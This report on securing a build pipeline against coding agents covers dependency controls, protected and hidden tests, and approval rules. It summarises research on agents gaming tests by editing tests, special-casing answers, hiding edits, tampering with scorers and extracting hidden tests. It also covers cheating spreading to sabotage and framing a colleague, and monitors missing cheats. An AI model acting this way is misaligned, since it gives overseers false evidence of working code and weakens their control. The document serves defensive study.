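A pin preserves whatever version the team chose. If the agent picked a version of the date package with a known flaw, the lockfile installs that version on every machine. The team needs to compare the lockfile with a vulnerability database every day, since researchers may discover a flaw long after the review.

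Pinning can also miss packages that the team didn't choose directly. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of updates for a large sample of npm projects. They compared how many packages could still change automatically in each project with and without its direct dependencies pinned. Pinning helped small projects, but the benefit shrank as the number of dependencies grew, and above 498 dependencies pinning became slightly harmful. About 26% of the GitHub repositories in their sample were that large.

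The reversal comes from how npm resolves version conflicts. If the invoice service and the date package both accept a range of versions of some package, npm can often install one version that satisfies both. If the service pins an exact version, npm may have to install a second copy for the date package. That copy can have further dependencies, each of which an attacker could compromise.

With 600 dependencies, the invoice service is above the threshold. By the researchers' formula, pinning only its 40 direct dependencies would leave about 2% more packages free to change, while a project with 100 dependencies would have about 12% fewer. The practice is therefore close to useless to the company against malicious updates, though not really dangerous. It also has a drawback, since the pinned projects averaged 2.7 vulnerable dependencies, compared with 2.1 for the others.

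A lockfile avoids most of this problem because it fixes the versions of all 600 packages. However, He and colleagues note that a package can't pass its lockfile on to the programs that use it, so the date package's lockfile can't fix the versions of its four dependencies for the invoice company. They also note that whenever someone regenerates the lockfile, every package with a version range may move to a newer version. An agent told to resolve an installation error might well delete the lockfile and create a new one, and the pull request could then change hundreds of packages. The team should ask for such a change to be split up or redone, since nobody can review it properly.

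An agent that can edit the lockfile can record the digest of a bad file in it. The digest check would still pass, because it confirms only that the downloaded file matches the lockfile. To catch this, the company can run a separate job that uses only code from the main branch. For each entry in the lockfile, the job looks up the same package and version in the company's record of approved packages and compares the digests. It rejects unknown entries and any download address outside the approved source. The job should read the lockfile as data and install nothing.

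### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Coding agents have their own dependencies, such as plugins, which developers often install from a marketplace. A plugin runs with the same access as the person using the agent. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit, but on September 17, 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that this pin did not work reliably in four widely used agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

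According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents asked for the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. The attack didn't require a click from the user or a mistake by the marketplace. Gaining control of a repository is plausible, since AIR had earlier reported that someone took over the repositories behind 925 agent skills, a similar kind of add-on.

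AIR found the flaw in May and told the four developers in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the developers' own pages on September 27.

| Agent | Status at September 27, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16; the release notes do not mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; the public list of changes includes the new check |
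| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

AIR has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and says that neither was affected. But the fix in Codex supports the technical point that, after fetching the code, the agent has to compare the commit it actually has with the pinned commit. Only the agent can make that comparison, so a better marketplace can't fully replace this check.

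The invoice team should update its agents, remove unused plugins and limit who can add plugin sources. It should also test its pins by changing one character of a digest in the lockfile, in a scratch copy of the repository, and then starting an installation. If the installation succeeds, the tool isn't checking the digest and the pins offer little protection.

### How long to wait for a new release

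Pinning keeps a package at one version until someone updates it, but that update can install a hijacked release. Attackers often take over a popular package, publish a malicious version and rely on automated systems to install it before anyone notices. AWS cites a finding by the monitoring company Datadog that 54% of JavaScript applications install some package version less than a day old. A release delay, often called a cooldown, makes the package manager ignore versions younger than a set age.

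Published detection times for ten attacks give a rough idea of how much a delay helps. AWS lists five recent attacks, and Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats* reports three older ones from research by JFrog. The other two are the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, which Bagmar and Saraf mention, and the unauthorised Cline release.

| Attack | Time until detection or removal | Shortest delay that avoids it |
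|---|---|---|
| TanStack (2026) | 30 minutes | One day |
| Bitwarden CLI (2026) | 93 minutes | One day |
| Axios (2026) | 2–3 hours | One day |
| LiteLLM (2026) | Under 3 hours | One day |
| Nx (2025) | 4–5 hours | One day |
| Cline (2026) | About 8 hours | One day |
| node-ipc (2026) | Under 24 hours | One day |
| ua-parser-js (2021) | Hours | One day |
| coa (2021) | Hours | One day |
| PyTorch (2022) | 5 days | Seven days |

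Waiting also postpones security fixes. Suppose 12 fixes a year matter to the invoice service, and the company would otherwise install each one on the day it came out. With a one-day delay, the service runs for 12 more days a year with a flaw that already has a published fix.

| Delay | Past attacks avoided | Added days a year with a fixable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 9 of 10 (90%) | 12 |
| Three days | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 |
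| Seven days | 10 of 10 (100%) | 84 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first day. Extending the delay from one day to three avoids no further attacks in this list, and extending it from three to seven avoids one. The two risks aren't equal, however. He and colleagues point out that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas a malicious package can do its damage as soon as it runs. An extra day with a flaw in the date package might do no harm, but it could do a lot if the flaw is in the internet-facing part of the service and attackers are already exploiting it.

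The percentages are probably too favourable. With only ten cases, nine successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 98%, even if the sample were random. The sample isn't random, because attacks on famous packages get noticed quickly and undiscovered attacks can't appear in it. William Woodruff reviewed a different set of ten attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week, according to Nesbitt (2026). The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, went undiscovered for about five weeks after the first malicious release, so none of these delays would have helped.

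Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects more broadly that age is a weak proxy for trust, since a patient attacker can wait. That is true, and matters most for obscure packages. He et al. cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages took 209 days on average to take down. A malicious package with a name similar to the date package's might have very few users and go unnoticed for months. The invoice team could briefly delay new versions of packages it already knows, and have a person review any unfamiliar package, whatever its age.

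There is also a moral objection. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, by Paterson, argues that people who wait rely on others to install the package first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, nobody would be there to notice an attack. But many detections don't depend on victims, because security companies install new packages to examine them, as they did with the one Mythos 5 published. Users had to discover the PyTorch case themselves, and it was the slowest in the list.

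A seven-day delay for ordinary updates, with a faster route for security fixes, seems best for the invoice company. To use the faster route, a developer should have to cite a published advisory that names the fixed version, because an attacker could easily describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The main drawback is then that ordinary improvements arrive a week late. Tassio (2026), who studied detection times in GitHub's advisory database, recommends a similar delay of eight days.

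Other projects have also chosen a seven-day delay. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, has offered a delay setting since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular repositories, or about 9%. Of the settings with a general delay, 64% used seven days. One repository had misspelled the setting's name, so its delay had no effect.

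Dependabot's delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. If an agent adds a package itself, the package manager or the mirror has to impose the delay. The JavaScript tool pnpm has applied a 24-hour delay by default since April 2026, and npm has had an equivalent setting since February, according to the blogger Robert, but it is off by default. Willison (2026) lists similar options in several other package managers, including pip and uv for Python. These settings are usually in files that an agent can edit, so the company should also enforce the delay somewhere the agent can't reach.

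### Block install scripts

Blocking install scripts protects the machine that installs a package. According to Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity*, ignoring these scripts would have been enough to avoid most of the major attacks of 2025, including the two Shai-Hulud campaigns. Cloudsmith, a package-hosting company, reports that the second campaign compromised more than 700 npm packages within hours of its detection and exposed about 14,000 secrets.

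The invoice company gets this protection from npm 12, which also requires approval for packages that have no install script but contain code npm would otherwise compile automatically (GitHub, 2026). In older versions, a dependency that npm fetched straight from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts turned off. In February, GitHub (2026) added a setting to refuse such dependencies and said it expected npm 12 to refuse them by default. A team on an older version should turn the setting on.

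Some packages need their scripts, often to compile code for the machine they run on. The date package almost certainly doesn't, so a request to approve a script for it would be a reason to look more closely. The approval list should have a named human owner, because the agent could otherwise approve scripts itself. Even then, blocking scripts doesn't stop malicious code in the rest of the package.

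### Serve approved packages from a mirror

The company can enforce most of these rules in one place by making all its machines install from a mirror that holds only approved packages. When the agent needs the date package, it submits a request with the name, version and reason. A person makes the checks described above. A job with no AI model then downloads the package and its four dependencies, confirms that they are old enough, records their digests and adds them to the mirror. The agent can't add packages itself. The team also has to lock down network access through the mirror, a path that OpenAI's agents exploited.

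Approval should not be permanent. Cloudsmith, which sells this kind of service, notes that Shai-Hulud hijacked packages that had long, legitimate histories and would have passed a scan when a company first downloaded them. The mirror therefore has to check everything it holds against new reports of malware and vulnerabilities, and be able to withdraw a version. Someone must then find out which builds used that version, because removing a file from the mirror doesn't remove it from an image already in production.

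The public registry, npm, does some of this screening itself. In July 2026, it began scanning new packages for malware before publication instead of afterwards. OpenSourceMalware doubts that this will change much, because npm is using the same detection software that earlier campaigns evaded. If the scan stops the crude attacks, the remaining ones may take longer to detect than those in the table above, and the company would have to reconsider its seven-day delay.

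The main drawback is the time people spend on reviews. If one in ten of the agent's 100 weekly pull requests needs a new package and each request takes 20 minutes to review, the team spends more than three hours a week on them. The team will be tempted to approve requests without looking. The agent may also find another way to finish its task, for instance by copying a package's code into the repository. The lockfile won't list the copied code, so a vulnerability check based on the lockfile will miss it. A reviewer who sees a large block of unfamiliar code should ask where it came from.

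An approved mirror is also easy to test. A weekly job can request a harmless unapproved package and a package version newer than the mirror allows. Both requests should fail. If either succeeds, someone has probably loosened a rule or left a route to the public registry open, and the team should find out which packages came in that way before closing the gap.

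## Keeping tests outside the agent's control

Isolation and package rules limit the damage an agent's code can do, but they don't show whether the code works. For that, the invoice team relies mainly on its tests. In an ordinary test job, however, the agent may have written the code, changed the tests and edited the test runner's settings. All three share one machine, so any of them could cause a pass to be reported even if the code doesn't work.

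SWE-bench is a widely used set of tasks built from real bugs in open-source projects. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), it runs the tests in the same container as the agent's change and accepts the results as reported. SWE-bench restores the official test files before running them, but a change can still alter the results by other means and pass almost every task without fixing anything.

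### Three ways to pass without doing the work

Suppose the invoice service adds 20% tax to an order and rounds the tax once, on the total. One test places an order for three items at €1.03 each. The items cost €3.09 and the tax is €0.618, which rounds to €0.62, so the correct total is €3.71. A developer asks the agent to show the tax on each line of the invoice. The agent changes the code to round the tax on each line, which gives €0.21 three times, so the total becomes €3.72 and the test fails.

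The agent could correct its calculation, but it could also get a pass in three other ways. It could edit the test so that €3.72 counts as correct. It could special-case the expected answer by adding a rule that returns €3.71 for this exact order and leaves every other invoice wrong. Or it could interfere with the program that runs or scores the tests so that it reports a pass whatever the total is.

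The table shows what happens if the team also runs the main branch's copy of the test and a test the agent has never seen, which uses five items instead of three.

| What the agent alters | Test in the pull request | Test from the main branch | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected total | Passes | Fails (€3.72, not €3.71) | Fails (€6.20, not €6.18) |
| The code, with a special case for this order | Passes | Passes | Fails (€6.20, not €6.18) |
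| The program that reports results | Passes | Appears to pass | Appears to pass, unless a separate machine compares the totals |

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, uses similar categories and counts changes to sample data, saved outputs and lists of skipped tests as test tampering. A rule that protects only the test files would miss all of these changes.

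### How often agents game tests

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed its tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. It modifies SWE-bench tasks and short programming puzzles by either changing one expected answer or adding a test that contradicts an existing one. Agents were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

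*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the puzzle part in November with Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents mostly solvable puzzles and let them edit everything in the working folder, including the tests.

| Study | Task | Agent or model | Share of tasks with gamed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Real projects, one wrong expected answer | GPT-5 | 76% |
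| Zhong and colleagues | Real projects, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Puzzles, one wrong expected answer | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| Ghosh | Impossible puzzles of both kinds | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| Ghosh | Impossible puzzles of both kinds | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| Ghosh | Impossible puzzles of both kinds | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% |
| Gabor and colleagues | 145 puzzles with sound tests | Codex / Claude Code / Gemini CLI | 0.7% / 2.1% / 0.7% |
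| Gabor and colleagues | Nine puzzles whose tests reject valid answers | Codex / Claude Code / Gemini CLI | 44% / 33% / 22% |

Agents rarely cheated when the tests were sound. Nine puzzles are too few to measure the rates precisely, but the jump in cheating when tests were wrong suggests that a wrong test is dangerous in itself, because it gives an agent a reason to look for a way around it.

On the real projects with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. All the cheats Ghosh found were special cases in the code, but in three runs Sonnet 5.5 also edited a test, ran it and then restored the original, so the edit did not appear in the final files. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent put the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any test.

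Visible tests miss more in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. *SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, because an agent that tried honestly and failed to make the features work together would also produce a gap. The gap is better evidence of how far visible tests can overstate quality.

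Clear instructions greatly reduce cheating in some models. One sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one, and "This session is recorded" cut it to six, with no measurable loss of honest passes. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% on one set of puzzles when Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose prompt with a strict one. But METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that telling OpenAI's o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. The invoice team should add such a sentence to its instruction file, since this takes little effort, but it should still protect the tests.

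The team can also ask the agent to report anything a reviewer should know. In Ghosh's experiment, the agents admitted all 55 cheats in a required final report, but Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of theirs beforehand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found models much less candid in hacking exercises. They did not reliably acknowledge cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. An admission is therefore useful, but a report without one is weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

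### Running protected tests

The invoice team needs a second test job that takes only the program's code from the pull request. The tests, their sample data, saved outputs and settings, and the workflow file that defines the job, all come from the main branch. The agent can still edit its own copies while it works, but the protected job must pass before the pull request can be merged. When Zhong and colleagues made tests read-only and reversed any edits before scoring, agents maintained their legitimate performance. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing tests, cheated much less, although agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

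Hidden tests guard against special-casing. Hiding every test cut successful cheating to nearly zero in the same study, but the agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. The company can leave most tests visible and hide a few dozen that combine features, such as a discounted order with a partial refund. Each hidden test must follow from the written requirements, or code that meets them will fail it.

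The hidden tests belong in a separate repository that the agent cannot read. Deleting them from the current version of the main repository is not enough, because its history keeps old copies. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of successful fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a harder version of SWE-bench came from finding the existing fix instead of working it out. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent, but Opus's scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access, which supports the finding.

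Running hidden tests can reveal them too. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites another METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early set of tasks, using various methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. The company should run its hidden tests only when a pull request is otherwise ready, on a machine without a network connection, and send the results to the reviewer instead of the agent. If the agent learns what a test contains, the team has to replace that test.

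*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants solutions or held-out tests as decoys where an agent can find them and records whether the agent accesses them. Every alert reflects a real access, but this method does not detect other kinds of cheating.

Hidden tests can still pass a shortcut or fail an honest solution. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which Claude Code passed both visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. They also saw honest solutions fail a hidden test because of an edge case or slow code. Failing a hidden test is therefore a reason to read the change closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

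Neither precaution stops code that interferes with the scoring program. Many test programs load the code they are testing into their own process, where it may be able to read the expected answers or change the results. In one METR task, the scorer had already calculated the correct answer, and o3's program found it and returned it. A fresh machine removes anything the agent left behind, but it doesn't help if the test loads the agent's code again.

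The stronger arrangement uses two machines. The invoice service runs on one, and a scorer on the other sends it orders and compares the returned totals with expected totals that never leave the scorer. This works for anything a customer could observe, but tests of the program's internal functions usually need to share a process with it. The extra machine also slows testing, so it makes sense to start with the checks where an error would do the most harm, such as those on totals, tax and access to customer records.

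Only the scorer should have the token used to report results to GitHub, and it should write its log to storage that the tested code cannot access. It should also check the number of test results against the expected number. If the main branch has 400 tests and only 380 produce a result, the job must fail.

A log of the agent's actions also helps. Ghosh found the edited and restored tests only because software outside the agent's sandbox had recorded every command. A second AI model that read the complete record caught all 55 cheats, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. However, that model came from the same family as the agents, and the tasks were single functions. On real projects, the monitors Zhong and colleagues tried caught only 42% to 65% of cheats. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility" when the agent was fitting the code to a wrong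 test.

The team can test the whole setup with a deliberate fault. Once a month, someone opens a pull request that makes every invoice one cent too high and edits the tests to match. If the protected job passes, it is running the wrong tests or using the wrong result.

### When a test ought to change

Agents often have to change tests. A new feature needs new tests, renaming a function breaks old ones, and some tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a prominent benchmark, are broken. A ban on editing tests would block useful work and preserve bad tests, which agents seem most inclined to cheat on.

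An agent that edits tests isn't necessarily cheating. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, Gemini CLI sometimes deleted test files after its code had passed, probably because it had been trained to tidy up. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden change to the tests as reward hacking, even if the agent's answer is correct. This definition is reasonable for measuring whether agents follow a rule, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the change was right.

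The protected job can treat an edited test as a proposal by running the new code against both the old tests and the agent's versions, then showing the reviewer where the results differ. New tests need little extra attention if all the old ones still pass. The job should flag a pull request that changes the code and deletes, skips or alters an existing test.

In the rounding example, the flag would show that the agent proposes to replace €3.71 with €3.72. The reviewer can then ask whoever is responsible for invoices whether tax should be rounded line by line. If so, the old test is out of date, and the test's owner approves the new version by its digest, so that any later edit cancels the approval. The protected job then runs again with that version. If the company still rounds once, the agent has to correct its code.

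If an agent opens 100 pull requests a week and 25 of them alter an existing test, checking those 25 at five minutes each takes the team about two hours. A team that gets too many flags could flag only changes to tests for code that handles money, access or customer data.

The agent also needs a way to report that a test looks wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, the cheating rate on contradictory tests from real projects fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

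### Whether cheating on tests spreads to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat on coding tests changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers taught models about cheats through prompts or invented documents, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to cheating. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

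The remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it is no longer learning to break a rule, and in Anthropic's study the cheating did not lead to broader misconduct.

Outside researchers have reproduced parts of this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI trained four openly available models and reliably got them to cheat, but the cheating did not consistently lead to broader misalignment. In runs where models learned about cheating only from documents, overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of the misalignment came from one scenario, in which an AI trading assistant can frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role. One small model did so 65% of the time. When the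 researchers described the cheats in prompts instead, the largest model learned to cheat with hardly any increase in misalignment.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on impossible coding puzzles. Runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat. They also tried teaching the model beforehand, through 56,000 invented documents, that cheating was acceptable. The model appeared to believe this but ended up more misaligned than models that had received no such documents.

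The evidence for inoculation prompts is mixed, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from them in their models. Inoculation may also leave cheating dependent on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time while the prompt was present and almost never after the researchers removed it. A 2025 study by Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect of inoculation. Training a model to cheat also does not always lead to broad misalignment. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained to cheat on coding tasks showed some other bad behaviour but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

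For the invoice company, which buys its agent, a special-cased test is not a sign that the agent will later sabotage the pipeline. The risk falls mainly on AI developers and on companies that train their own agents with test results as the reward, because training then reinforces every successful cheat. They need to protect their tests before training begins. If a cheat still gets through, METR recommends fixing the scoring code instead of penalising the model, because a penalised model might learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch.

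## Reviewing changes to build and deployment files

Protected tests can show that an invoice total is right, but not whether a new line in the release workflow gives a job more access than it needs. Someone who understands the pipeline has to read such a change before the team merges it. The invoice team can't review all 20 of the agent's daily pull requests that closely, so it has to decide which files need this review.

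### Which files need a named person's approval

The team can start with the jobs that hold credentials and list every file that each job reads or executes. For the release job, this includes the workflow file, the scripts it calls, the lockfile and the instructions for building the container image. The team then adds the files that affect how it checks later changes, such as agents' instruction files. The company assigns ownership of most of these files to three developers who know the pipeline well, so that two are usually available.

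| Files | What an edit could change | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow files | Which jobs run, when, and with what permissions | Two pipeline owners |
| Deployment scripts and server definitions | What runs beside the production credential | Two pipeline owners |
| Build scripts, test settings and the container's build instructions | What the test and release jobs execute | One pipeline owner |
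| Dependency list, lockfile and install-script approvals | Which outside code enters the release | The package reviewer |
| Agent instructions, skills and tool settings | What later agent sessions and AI reviewers read and run | One pipeline owner |
| The file that names approvers | Who has to read the other files | Two pipeline owners |

Agent settings also belong on this list, but they are easy to overlook because many look like documentation. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with settings for coding agents. In 409 (15.4%), the settings either named a package for one of the agent's tools without fixing its version, or let the agent run a very broad class of commands without asking. As with any unpinned package, reviewers can object only when the setting first appears. The researchers counted what the settings declared and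 did not measure harm, and their search favoured repositories that advertise agent tools.

A list can also be too long. If it covered every configuration file, the pipeline owners would spend their time reviewing changes to spelling dictionaries and code formatting settings, and would soon approve requests without reading them.

### How approval rules work

GitHub offers two ways to require approval from particular reviewers for changes to particular files. A file called CODEOWNERS lists the people or teams responsible for each path, and a setting makes their approval compulsory. If a file has several owners, approval from one is enough. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes the newer method, which lets administrators require a set number of approvals from particular teams for particular files. GitHub (2025) gave the example of a rule requiring two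 approvals for changes to workflow files and other files in YAML, the text format teams use for most pipeline configuration.

The invoice company needs the newer rule for the files that require two approvals. That rule is part of the repository's settings, so an agent that can edit every file still can't remove it. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, however, the patterns apply in order, so a careless exclusion later in the list can cancel the protection that an earlier pattern gave a file.

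Both methods take effect at the merge, by which time the test job may already have run the edited files. For private repositories on its paid plans, GitHub also has a stricter rule that rejects any push containing a change to a listed path, except from accounts the team has exempted. The invoice company could use this rule to stop the agent from pushing workflow changes. The agent would describe the change it needs, and a developer would make it. This extra step is reasonable for workflow files, which change rarely, but it would be tiresome for lockfiles.

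A required approval provides little protection if it can come from the person who wrote the agent's prompt, since that person has usually steered the work and wants it finished. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub does not count that person's approval on Copilot's pull requests. The same protection may be missing for an agent that works through another bot account, if GitHub cannot connect that account with the developer who gave the instructions. The team should test this with each agent it uses.

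Approvals also have to lapse when the code changes. If a pipeline owner approves a pull request at 10:00 and the agent pushes a small correction at 10:05 that also touches the deploy script, the earlier approval can still count by default. GitHub can dismiss an approval whenever the set of changes differs from what the reviewer saw. It also offers a milder rule, under which earlier approvals stand but somebody other than the last person to push must approve the latest version. GitHub recommends dismissal for teams that worry about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request, which is a reasonable concern when an agent can push at any hour.

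Dismissing approvals creates extra work, because merging one pull request can alter what another would change, and the second then needs a new approval. With 20 pull requests open in a day, this will happen regularly, which is another reason to keep the list of protected files short.

By default, anyone with write access, which may include an agent's account, can dismiss a review that blocks a change if the reviewer isn't available. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits dismissal to chosen people, teams or apps, and the invoice company should limit it to the pipeline owners. The company should also check who can bypass the rules, since GitHub lets administrators exempt particular roles, teams and apps.

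The team can test these protections with a harmless pull request from the agent's account that changes a comment in a workflow file. An approval from a developer who isn't a pipeline owner should not be enough to merge it. After two owners approve, another small push should cancel their approvals. If either test fails, the team needs to look through recent merges for protected files that changed without the right approval.

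### What SLSA requires of source control

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public standard that grades how well an organisation protects its source code and builds. SLSA's *Source* page sets out four levels for source control.

| Level | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the full history of each branch, with tamper-resistant records of who changed it, when, and under which rules |
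| 3 | Have the system enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches continuously |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch |

At level 4, approval must cover the final version of the change, including anything the author added during the review. The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent can't be one of the two. If the invoice company's agent uploads a change from its own account, two people have to review it, so the company's usual single approval isn't enough.

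The company could technically meet level 4 with less effort by having the agent push from a developer's account, because the developer would then count as the uploader. But the developer might never have read the code, and without a separate account for the agent, GitHub would not hold its jobs for approval. Having two reviewers better fits the standard's purpose, which is to stop one party from changing the software alone.

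SLSA also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, and gives the update tool Dependabot as an example. The exemption requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A coding agent might meet the wording of this requirement, since its supplier controls its code. But a stranger's bug report can change what the agent does, which is not true of a tool that follows fixed rules. The invoice company would do better not to exempt its agent.

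Even if the company turns off the review rule for an afternoon to release an urgent fix, its record of continuous enforcement has to start again from a later revision. Customers who rely on that record can then see the gap.

### How often agents change these files

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied five coding agents and found that 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests (7.1%) changed a pipeline configuration file. For planning reviews, this share is more useful than the share of file changes, because a single edited line can be enough to require a pipeline owner's review. Of the agents' 711,923 file changes, 7,817 (about 1.1%) were to pipeline configuration files. The abstract gives this share as 3.25%, but that figure counts the 23,161 changes to YAML files of any kind.

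Ghaleb also found that pipeline jobs succeeded about equally often whether or not the pull request changed the pipeline (75.6% and 74.9%), and concluded that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. This is good evidence that the changes work, but not that they are safe, because a job with far too many permissions succeeds just as easily as one with the right ones.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, by Soualhi and Suleiman, examines what happens to such changes afterwards, using 26,999 merged pull requests, mostly by agents, from two datasets. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure files, which include pipeline, container and server definitions. Another 4.4% to 5.3% changed infrastructure files but not application code.

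The researchers studied reviews by comparing mixed pull requests with similar ones that changed only application code. In the two datasets, 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' mixed pull requests merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 19.0% of people's. The agents' unreviewed changes typically merged in about half an hour.

The changes Soualhi and Suleiman call uninspected are those on which nobody else left a written trace. A maintainer may still have read the change carefully and merged it without comment, or may have been the person running the agent. To make the second case less likely, they also looked only at contributors with no formal role in the project. Somebody other than the author reviewed 82.7% of the pull requests by people in this group and 63.6% of those by agents. The gap is smaller here, but agents' pull requests were still reviewed less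 often.

The two datasets give opposite results on whether infrastructure files make reviewers more careful. In the larger one, agents' mixed changes got a formal review more often than their application-only changes (53.1% against 47.5%). In the smaller one, mixed changes got a formal review less often (36.2% against 52.5%), though that comparison rests on only 80 pairs. A team therefore can't rely on reviewers to pay attention to a sensitive file without a rule requiring it.

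Both studies use data from 2025, and agents have since become much more capable, so the shares may be different now. Both also draw on versions of the same collection of agent pull requests from popular open-source projects, so they overlap. Neither covers private company repositories, which may have stricter rules. Soualhi and Suleiman include only merged pull requests, which leaves out changes that reviewers rejected. Their larger dataset also lacks about 95% of the pull requests by Claude Code, because GitHub's interface did not supply the lists of changed files.

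### AI reviewers as approvers

With so many changes to read, teams will want to let an AI model approve some of them. Copilot's reviewer can approve pull requests once an administrator turns the option on. Its approvals then count towards the number a repository requires, and administrators can limit them to certain file paths. GitHub (2026) has extended the reviewer's automatic reviews to pull requests by Copilot's own coding agent. If a repository requires only one approval, an agent's change might then reach the main branch before a person has read it.

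Copilot's reviewer is a poor choice to approve changes to build and deployment files. GitHub's page *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* says the reviewer ignores lockfiles such as package-lock.json, as well as the settings file for a common JavaScript testing tool. Copilot's approval therefore doesn't cover the lines that decide which packages enter the release.

A pull request on GitHub can change the instructions for its own AI review, whether or not the author intends this. In July, GitHub (2026) began having its AI reviewer read instructions from the branch under review, so that teams could try out new instructions before merging them. The files it reads include AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which many coding agents also use. If a pull request edits one of these files, the team should disregard the AI review and have a pipeline owner review the pull request.

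AI reviewers also miss a lot of malicious code. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six combinations of reviewing tool and model. They detected between 42% and 79% of harmful changes when the whole change was in one pull request, and fewer in harder settings. Most of the models were small, and stronger ones may do better. But the best combination still missed about one harmful change in five, which is too many for a reviewer with the final say over production credentials.

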